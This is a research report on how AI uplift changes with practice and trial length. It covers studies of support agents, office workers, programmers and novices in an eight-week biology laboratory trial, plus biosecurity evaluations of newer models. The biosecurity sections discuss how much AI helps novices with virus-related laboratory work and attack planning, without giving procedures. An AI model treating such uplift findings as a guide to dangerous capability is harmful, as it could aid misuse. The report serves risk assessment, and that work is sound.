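- The global effect compares always having AI with never having it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, or 4 minutes.
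- The skilling effect compares people without AI, according to whether they used it before. Here it is 54 − 90, a loss of 36 minutes.

It follows from these definitions that:

minutes saved when the same person works with and without AI = global effect − skilling effect

In the example, this is 4 − (−36) = 40 minutes, ten times the true saving. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision tools and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they used the tool.

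The error reverses if AI teaches people something that lasts, as it did for the undergraduates and may have done for some customer-support agents. Suppose that after a year with AI the developer took 36 minutes with it and only 45 without it. The same-person ratio would be 45 ÷ 36, or 1.25, although the uplift from a year of access would be 54 ÷ 36, or 1.5. The same-person comparison would miss the part of the benefit that remains when the AI is switched off.

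Problems that appear later, such as code that is hard to maintain, matter less to someone who plans to misuse AI and needs a result only once. Lost or missing skills still matter if a later step requires working without AI or noticing that something has gone wrong. In that case, a session that tested only written plans would overstate how much AI helps someone who copied its answers, and could understate how much it helps someone who spent months using it as a tutor.

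## Does uplift grow as the same people keep using AI?

Several research teams have followed AI users for months. In most of these studies, most of the gain from AI came early, and it then grew slowly or not at all. New customer support employees are an exception. Their gain grew quickly at first, but it may shrink as colleagues without AI become more experienced.

Results can improve over time even if people haven't become better at using AI. Developers release better models during the same months, and people who get little from a tool tend to stop using it, so the remaining users are a more successful group. People who don't use AI also change over time. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of programmers' activity logs, found that the amount of typing rose among both AI users and non-users. Researchers who had followed only the AI users might have attributed the whole increase to AI.

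### New agents in customer support

In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) describe a study they ran with Lindsey Raymond on 5,179 customer-support agents. About 1,300 of them received an AI assistant that suggested replies during technical-support chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. Agents received the assistant in phases, so this is a staggered-adoption study.

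On average, agents with the assistant resolved 14% more customer issues per hour. The gain was as high as 35% for the fifth of agents with the least experience or the lowest earlier output. It was negligible for the top fifth, whose customers were in some cases slightly less satisfied. Newer and less productive agents probably gained most because the assistant had been trained on successful conversations, so it passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else. These figures come from the 2023 working paper; the journal version appeared in 2025.

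In a chart of output by months in the job, all groups began at about 1.75 resolved issues per hour. Agents who had the assistant from their first day reached about 3.4 after five months, while agents who never had it reached about 2.6 after ten. Agents who received it in their fifth month reached about 3.2 by the tenth. A trial on the agents' first day might therefore have found no uplift, which fits the argument that short trials understate how much AI helps.

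The chart gives simple averages, so the differences it shows may not all be due to the assistant. At ten months, agents who had received the assistant in month five resolved 23% more issues than those who never had it (3.2 ÷ 2.6), compared with the study's average gain of 14%. Newer agents gain more than average, but the groups may also have differed in ability. If struggling agents left the company, the averages would rise even if nobody improved.

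Brynjolfsson and Li report that within four months, agents with AI outperformed agents without it who had been in the job more than twice as long. AI seems to have helped newcomers gain the usual benefits of experience sooner. This kind of advantage shrinks if everyone eventually reaches a similar level. Suppose, as an invented example, that every agent starts at 1.75 issues per hour and can reach at most 3.5, and that an agent closes half of the remaining gap every six months without AI or every three months with it.

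| Months in the job (invented) | Issues per hour without AI | Issues per hour with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 3.06 | 3.39 | 1.11 |
| 24 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 1.03 |

In this case, a first-day trial would measure no gain, a test at six months would measure a gain of 17%, and a test at two years would measure only 3%, although the tool had been useful all along. An employer whose agents usually leave within a year would keep most of the benefit, because it would always have new agents.

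*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with agents who handle refunds, returns and similar problems on Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. There too, agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial improved most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. So a tool that helps beginners may hurt experts' work, at least when it disrupts a way of working that already suits the experts. But Ni and colleagues grouped agents by earlier ratings, so these results do not show how one agent's gain changes with experience.

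### What happened when the assistant failed

Brynjolfsson and Li used unexpected outages of the customer-support assistant to test whether agents had learned from it. During outages, agents who had used it still did better than agents who had never had it. They had apparently remembered good answers, much as the undergraduates in the essay experiment remembered what a chatbot had explained. Comparing the same agent with and without AI would therefore miss part of the gain.

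The outage result may not apply to other work. Customers often ask the same questions, so an agent who sees a good reply many times will probably learn it, while a programmer who accepts different code each day gets less repetition. The outages were also only occasional, so they do not show how long the agents' advantage would last if the company withdrew the tool permanently.

### Six months with Copilot in the office

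The newest support agents were learning a job and a tool at the same time, so people who already know their work are better subjects for measuring the effect of tool skill alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with such people, 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs for email, documents and video meetings. The firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months.

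Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email threads as before, so their uplift ratio on email was about 1.4.

The saving appeared in the first month and lasted for the rest of the trial, and Dillon and colleagues don't describe it growing. Practice at using Copilot for email and any improvements to the software during the trial should both have increased the saving, so the flat result counts against a large effect from either.

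The share of workers who used Copilot in a given week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. If the people who stopped were those it had never helped, the average saving per active user would rise even if nobody got better at using Copilot, and researchers could mistake this selection effect for learning. For example, if the average saving across everyone with access stayed at 1.3 hours, the saving per active user would rise 49%, from about 2.4 hours to 3.5. Dillon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing everyone offered Copilot, including those who stopped using it, with everyone who was not.

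Time spent in meetings did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot more in the meetings program than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change their email habits on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten or replace a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Participants with more such colleagues did not change their meetings significantly more than others did, but even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a whole firm reorganises around AI.

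How much workers used Copilot seems to have depended more on their employer than on their own habits. Workers used it in about 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm accounted for about 26% of the variation in use, while earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for about 12%. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may explain the difference between firms, but they could not observe either.

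The trial also cannot show whether people did anything valuable with the hours they saved, because it measured only how they spent their time. Some people in the control group obtained Copilot too, and everyone could use other chatbots. The trial therefore measured the benefit of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already used, which may be smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

### New and experienced Claude users

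In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-term users of its chatbot Claude, using conversations from a single week in February 2026. Conversations with people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with newer users.

Part of this gap arose because the two groups brought different kinds of task. When Anthropic compared users making the same narrow type of request, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after the researchers also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country. Better models are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups were using Claude in the same week and the last comparison adjusts for the model they chose.

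Differences between the people are much harder to rule out. Anthropic notes that early users chose to join early, and many may have been programmers or others who would have done well with Claude from the start. Controlling for the task does not remove that advantage, because two people can ask for the same thing with different levels of skill.

Anthropic also warns about survivorship, since people who signed up a year ago and then gave up do not appear in the data. This alone could produce most of the gap Anthropic found. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, for an average of 50%. After six months, 40 of the stronger users remain but only 20 of the weaker ones. The average is now 53.3%, more than 3 points higher, although nobody has improved.

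Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so code that seemed fine in the conversation but failed a day later could still count as a success. Experienced users may also explain their goals more clearly, which would make success easier to recognise as well as easier to achieve. If so, part of the 4 points would come from Claude recognising more of their successes.

The comparison could also understate learning. Anthropic grouped people by when they signed up, so someone who joined a year ago but had used Claude only twice counted as more experienced than a keen user who joined in December.

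Even if learning explained the whole gap, the gain would be modest. Anthropic also describes the 5-point gap as a 10% higher success rate, which implies that newer users succeeded about half the time. A 4-point gain from there means about 8% more successful conversations. Experienced users may gain in other ways, because they brought harder tasks and used Claude more for work. They were also less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds, so chatbot use does not fit the idea that users generally progress from asking for small pieces of help to delegating entire jobs. However, coding work had been moving to more automated products, so some experienced users may have been delegating there instead.

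### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's early-2025 trial with experienced programmers is one of the few with evidence on how much participants had used a tool before, though its tools are now out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 19% slowdown, an uplift ratio of 0.84, based on 16 developers and 246 tasks that took two hours on average.

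Almost all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before the trial, typically for tens to hundreds of hours. Only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor that most of them worked with during the trial. The slowdown was similar for developers with earlier Cursor experience, and METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

This is weak evidence that practice does not help. The trial had 16 developers, so splitting them by experience leaves about seven in one group and nine in the other. METR warns that the trial was too small for such comparisons to be reliable. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, and if they left the hardest ones until last, that could have hidden an improvement.

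Still, the trial's results make it less likely that people learn very fast. In the earlier hypothetical power-law example, the time for an assisted task fell from 70 minutes to about 41 over the first 50 hours. A drop that large would probably have shown up even in a small trial, but a 10% improvement could easily have been hidden by noise. The developers also had experience with other AI tools, so they may have done much of their learning before the trial began.

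METR's clearest finding about experience is that the developers misjudged the effect of AI after using it. They expected it to cut their time by 24% before they started, and believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that took an hour without AI, they would have thought they needed 48 minutes with AI when they really needed about 71.

Surveys that follow the same people over time are poor evidence of learning. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and compared answers from 94 of them. In both surveys, the developers said AI sped up their work, especially repetitive coding and quick prototypes. In the second, those most worried about becoming dependent on the tools reported the largest gains. They may have been right, but developers in METR's study were just as confident about a gain that did not exist.

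Misjudging speed could also slow learning. People usually improve by dropping methods that do not work, and a programmer who thinks a slow method saves time has no reason to drop it. Showing users how long their tasks actually take might help them learn faster than practice alone.

### The same developers over 28 months

The most detailed long-run evidence comes from the software company that asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, and its main analysis used the 564 who were active for at least three months. Usage logs recorded when each person started using Cursor or Claude Code. The researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after that date with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

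Each developer serves as their own baseline, so stable differences in ability cannot explain the results. The table shows output relative to what He et al. estimate it would have been without AI. The stricter method bases that estimate only on colleagues who had not yet started using AI.

| Months after first AI use | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
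| Stricter method | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Under both methods, most of the gain appeared in the first month. The later figures rise and fall without a steady trend, and under the stricter method they are not statistically significant from the sixth month on. That method may understate the gain, because by early 2026 nearly all developers had adopted AI, leaving few for comparison.

He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain grows with use. They base this on the number of lines of code that each developer had written with AI, which predicted output better than months since adoption did. Their preferred estimate is roughly:

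output with AI ÷ output without AI = 1.12 × (1 + lines written with AI)^0.025

The 1.12 is the gain from starting to use AI. After that, each doubling of the number of lines goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests. The ratio is 1.33 after 1,000 lines and about 10% higher, at 1.46, after 50,000, which is close to typical use at the company in April 2026. Using other formulas, He and colleagues estimated the April 2026 ratio at between 1.40 and 1.59.

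Higher output may also cause more AI use. A developer who writes more code for any reason, such as a new project that suits AI, will accumulate more AI-written lines. The heaviest quarter of users produced roughly three times as many pull requests as expected, while the lightest users gained nothing. But the heavy users' gain was already that large in their first month, before they had much time to learn. Their jobs may have suited AI better, or they may have been unusually productive at the time.

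He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that has the same problem. The engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but those may have been their busiest weeks anyway.

The company's developers also received better models as they gained experience. He and colleagues checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no significant change. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the check could have missed an improvement. It also could not detect benefits that reached everyone, including non-users, such as better automated review. Across the company, output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues cannot say how much of the rise beyond their estimate of about 1.5 times was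 due to AI.

The gain from AI varied more clearly with the age of the code than with months of experience. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A developer who moved from an old repository to a new one could therefore gain more from AI over time without getting better at using it.

At Anthropic, too, employees were learning while their tools improved. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the same employee's output rose as that person adopted new AI tools. Because the study followed individuals, the rise can't be due to stronger employees replacing weaker ones. But the study does not show how much these employees would have improved with the old tools.

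### How large the effect of practice is

For scale, the table compares the change at the software company between the first month and the ninth with the growth in uplift on the invented practice curves from earlier in the report. All but the delayed curve start from an uplift of 1.08 at hour 4, and they differ in how much that ratio grows by hour 64.

| Case | Earlier uplift | Later uplift | Later ÷ earlier |
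|---|---|---|---|
| Invented power law, floor of 30 minutes | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Invented exponential, floor of 30 minutes | 1.08 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Invented exponential, floor of 50 minutes | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Invented delayed exponential | 0.87 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| He and colleagues, main method | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| He and colleagues, stricter method | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.06 |

The company's figures are closest to the curve that levels off early. The possible 8% gain among experienced Claude users is about the same size, and the saving from Copilot did not grow. For someone who already knows their job and has used AI regularly for a month, a reasonable estimate is that practice will add around 10% over the following half year or more. The true figure could be zero, because none of these studies fully separates learning from other changes.

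But an hours-long trial ends well before the first month does, and monthly data do not show what happens in between. A programmer who works with AI all day passes 64 hours of use in under two weeks, while someone who uses it for an hour each working day takes about three months. If practice brings rapid early gains, heavy users could make most of them before researchers record the first monthly figure. A trial with complete beginners could therefore still understate the gain substantially, even if a trial with people who have used the tool for a month would be about right.

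These studies also provide little evidence about long practice with an unchanging tool. Developers at the software company began with Cursor, mostly moved to Claude Code from July 2025, and lost access to Cursor in February 2026. The models changed as well. Some of what the developers had learned may have stopped being useful with each change. Employers can expect their staff to face similar changes. But Expert A asked how much people could get out of one released model after years of practice, and nobody has yet followed users of an unchanged model for that long. The question is most pressing for models with downloadable weights, because users can keep the same version for as long as they like.

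## An eight-week biology trial beside shorter ones

In software, short trials and long-run studies usually tested different tools on different work. Biology offers a closer comparison because two studies gave novices AI models of the same generation, from mid-2025. In one study, participants had up to 13 hours to solve problems at a computer. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The computer-based study found a large uplift, while the laboratory trial found none on its main measure. The studies differed in several ways besides length, so this comparison alone can't show that uplift shrinks as the work gets longer.

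### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours in total. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

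Participants worked alone on five tasks, had to find out for themselves how to do each one, and could try each as often as they liked. Three "core" tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the success rates.

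| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the trial's main measure, on which only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

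After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, whereas the uplift ratios for programmers compared times.

Participants with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as finishing on the last day of the trial, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people finishing rather than faster work.

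The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit on its main measure. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks with AI. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large uplift from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

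### How opinions changed over the trial

Between weeks 2 and 8, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows a manual technique better than text does.

Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models' limits, because the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The mix of tasks may also have contributed. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. If participants spent more of the later weeks on tasks the models were bad at, their opinion of AI could have fallen even as they got better at using it.

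There is little sign that practice with AI helped. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to examine. But struggling participants may have asked AI for more help, which would hide any benefit from heavier use.

### Up to 13 hours at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Ten novices without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it.

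AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it.

Participants in the study also recorded their best answer at regular intervals. On most of the problem sets, the AI group's scores rose as they worked while the other group's barely changed, so a shorter session would have shown less benefit from AI. The rise may have little to do with skill at using the tool, because someone who asks a model more questions about one problem can reach a better answer without getting any better at asking.

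AI did not help on every problem. On a long design task, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, so there was less for AI to find.

### Help that users left unused

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%, so a novice who had copied that model's answers would have nearly doubled their score. On a broader test of laboratory knowledge, novices with AI scored 42% and the best model alone scored 61%.

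This is the elicitation gap, and it means users missed some of the available uplift. They could gain it through practice, training or a better interface, without any improvement in the model.

Distrust may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Novices often cannot tell which answer is right, so when they check, they may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, though deferring would be a bad habit on problems where the models are usually wrong.

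The comparison with the best model also exaggerates the gap, because nobody knew in advance which model would do best on a given test. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, almost exactly the average for the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%, though a few participants had found some of those questions online.

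A chatbot cannot grow cells, so researchers cannot measure the gap by giving it the participants' laboratory task. They instead have to judge how good its advice was and whether participants followed it.

### When every step has to succeed

The two studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure required success at all three core tasks. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three as the product of the chances of completing each one.

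If that is right, small gains multiply. In an invented example, a project has three steps and a novice has a 40% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the chance per step rises to 56% and the chance of passing all three rises to 17.6%, 2.74 times as high (1.4³). The table shows how much the result depends on the details.

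| Invented case | All three steps without AI | All three steps with AI | Uplift for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises every step from 40% to 56% | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.74 |
| AI raises two steps and does nothing for the third | 6.4% | 12.5% | 1.96 |
| AI raises two steps but halves success at the third | 6.4% | 6.3% | 0.98 |
| AI raises every step, and the same people pass all of them | 40% | 56% | 1.40 |

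Bad advice at one step can cancel the gains from good advice at the other two. The last row shows that gains do not multiply across steps if success depends mainly on who is doing the work, because the same able people pass every step. The uplift for the whole project is then no larger than the uplift for one step.

The real trial seems to lie between these extremes. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If these successes were unrelated, only about 2% of people would have managed both, yet 6.6% completed all three core tasks. So some participants were much more capable than others, and an assessor cannot calculate the gain over a long project by multiplying together the estimated gain of 1.42 for each task.

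A trial's length also affects how much of AI's benefit appears as extra successes. If an attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 14% with it, the ratio of success rates after one attempt is 1.4. After ten attempts, 65% of people have succeeded without AI and 78% with it, a ratio of only 1.2. With enough time, nearly everyone succeeds, but people with AI finish sooner. A long trial that counted only final successes could miss that benefit.

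### Why the contrast does not isolate time

The laboratory trial was at least 12 times as long as a session in the computer-based study. Its participants also needed manual skill, had to complete a chain of steps to succeed, and were judged on physical results instead of answers. Any of these differences could have reduced the uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

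Manual skill cannot be the whole explanation, because AI gave little advantage even in a part of the laboratory trial that participants did at a computer. Before assembling DNA, they had to work out which materials they needed and request them. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but requested the right materials about as often as participants without it.

Short computer-based studies have not always found a large uplift either. The same review describes two studies on planning a biological attack, an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Both used older models, so the large gain that Zhang and colleagues found probably comes more from better models and different tasks than from the length of the sessions.

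To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to give the same tasks to similar people for different periods, or compare the two groups repeatedly during one trial. The laboratory trial recorded when each person succeeded, but it released tasks on different dates and let participants choose what to work on. If the gap between the groups changed from week 2 to week 8, the change could therefore come from the tasks rather than from the passage of time.

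### Did the trial understate what the models could do?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, argues in a post for METR that a trial measures a model's capability combined with its users' ability to draw on it. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. For both reasons, a trial could understate how much the model eventually helps.

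Righetti notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image and so may have missed some help, such as a model spotting a problem in a photograph of an experiment. But Righetti says more data is needed on whether images help, and Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells.

Righetti says that trials could overstate uplift as well as understate it. The Active Site trial could have done so by providing a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a person acting alone would have to obtain, and by removing safety filters that ordinary users would face. Righetti also takes the result as evidence that the risk from AI in biology was lower in 2025 than most experts had inferred from tests of the models alone.

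Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task and found that the models had caused many of the failures (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded (21%), which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%.

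If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at the manual work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. This strengthens the case that a new trial would find more uplift, but it does not show that the old one underestimated the 2025 models. Righetti's argument that slow learning hides uplift is supported only by the failures that badly written questions caused, since a more skilled user could have got more from the same model. When a model gives wrong advice even to a skilled user, practice will help only if users learn to notice it.

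### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
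|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. However, their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for novices more than how much AI helps.

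Many respondents lowered their estimates of risk after learning the result. The median forecast for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how often the 2025 models had given wrong advice.

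### Evidence on late-2026 models

No one has published a repeat of the laboratory trial with late-2026 models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new biology tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. They include predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support and running a simulated laboratory, but none measures how well novices do real laboratory work with the model.

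Knowledge tests suggest the potential uplift has grown. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a virology test, not counting questions it refused to answer. On a version of the same test, novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 5% without AI and 28% with mid-2025 models. A novice who could copy the new model's answers would score far above 28%, but nobody has tested whether real users would trust the model enough to do so.

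Other tests show that the newest models still struggle to turn knowledge into a complete plan. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA work from start to finish. The models handled many individual steps, but the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6% overall. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), models had to choose a laboratory's next experiment from its real records. The best model met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge, so an experienced biologist might get much more out of them than a novice.

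In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied the tool skill separately by pairing five biologists with people expert in using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that good tool skill can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, at least in a written plan. The exercise does not measure uplift, because every team had AI.

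In Anthropic's wider tests of the model, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. These tests used small panels. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that some may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

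## Why a longer trial is not automatically a better one

The eight-week laboratory trial gave participants far more practice than an afternoon could. A year-long trial could isolate the effect of AI over a year, but only if access to AI remained the one difference between the groups, and that becomes harder to maintain every month. Developers release new models, people in the control group start using AI, and participants drop out. Participants who choose their own tasks may also withhold the ones they don't want to do without AI.

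### Biases that grow with time

It is difficult to keep an AI tool the same throughout a year-long trial, as a drug trial can with a pill. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 when Zhang and colleagues were halfway through testing novices on biology problems, and the researchers let participants use it, as people outside the study could. Only 11% did, with no significant effect on the results. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, the researchers replaced the model with a retrained version in time for the fifth week. Neither change seems to have mattered much, but a year-long trial could span several generations of model, making it hard to separate the effects of participants' learning from those of better tools.

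Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. Suppose AI always saves 30 minutes per task. If 90% of the AI group and 10% of the control group use it, the groups' average times differ by 24 minutes. If use in the control group later rises to 60%, the difference falls to 9 minutes, although AI still saves as much time per task. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the benefit had shrunk.

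*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking who actually uses AI and calculating two figures. The main one compares the groups as assigned, regardless of use, and here it is 9 minutes. The second divides that by the difference in use between the groups: 9 ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) = 30 minutes. This second figure is correct only if assignment affects people's work solely by changing whether they use AI, and it describes only people whose use depended on their group. It leaves out the keenest users, who would find a way to use AI in either group and may gain the most.

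Dropout causes bias when one group loses more people than another. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 participants left the group that had a debunking conversation with an AI, 3 left a group that had an irrelevant conversation, and none left a group that received a list of information. Those who left trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed. In a trial of how much AI helps, the control group may lose more people, because its members have to keep working without a tool they want.

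Researchers can use a method called Lee bounds to estimate how much dropout could have biased a trial's result. They remove either the highest or the lowest results from the group that kept more people, until both groups have kept the same share. In an invented example, ten people with AI finish a task in 30, 34, 38 and so on up to 66 minutes, averaging 48. Eight of ten people without AI finish, averaging 60 minutes, so AI seems to save 12. Removing the two fastest AI users reduces the saving to 8 minutes, and removing the two slowest raises it to 16. If half of the control group had left, with the same average among those who stayed, the range would be 2 to 22 minutes. The method assumes that nobody who stayed in the control group would have left if given AI. As more people leave, the trial measures the effect less precisely, however long it has run.

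### METR's second developer trial

METR (2026) ran into several of these problems in its second trial with open-source developers, which began in August 2025. The data cover 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects. As in the first trial, developers described each task they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

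| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so its results are compatible with either a small slowdown or a speedup. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster suggests that AI had become more useful, but it doesn't establish why, because the tools had improved, the developers had more practice, and only ten of the original 16 returned.

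METR considers the estimates unreliable mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed many of the people who expected to gain most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept such tasks.

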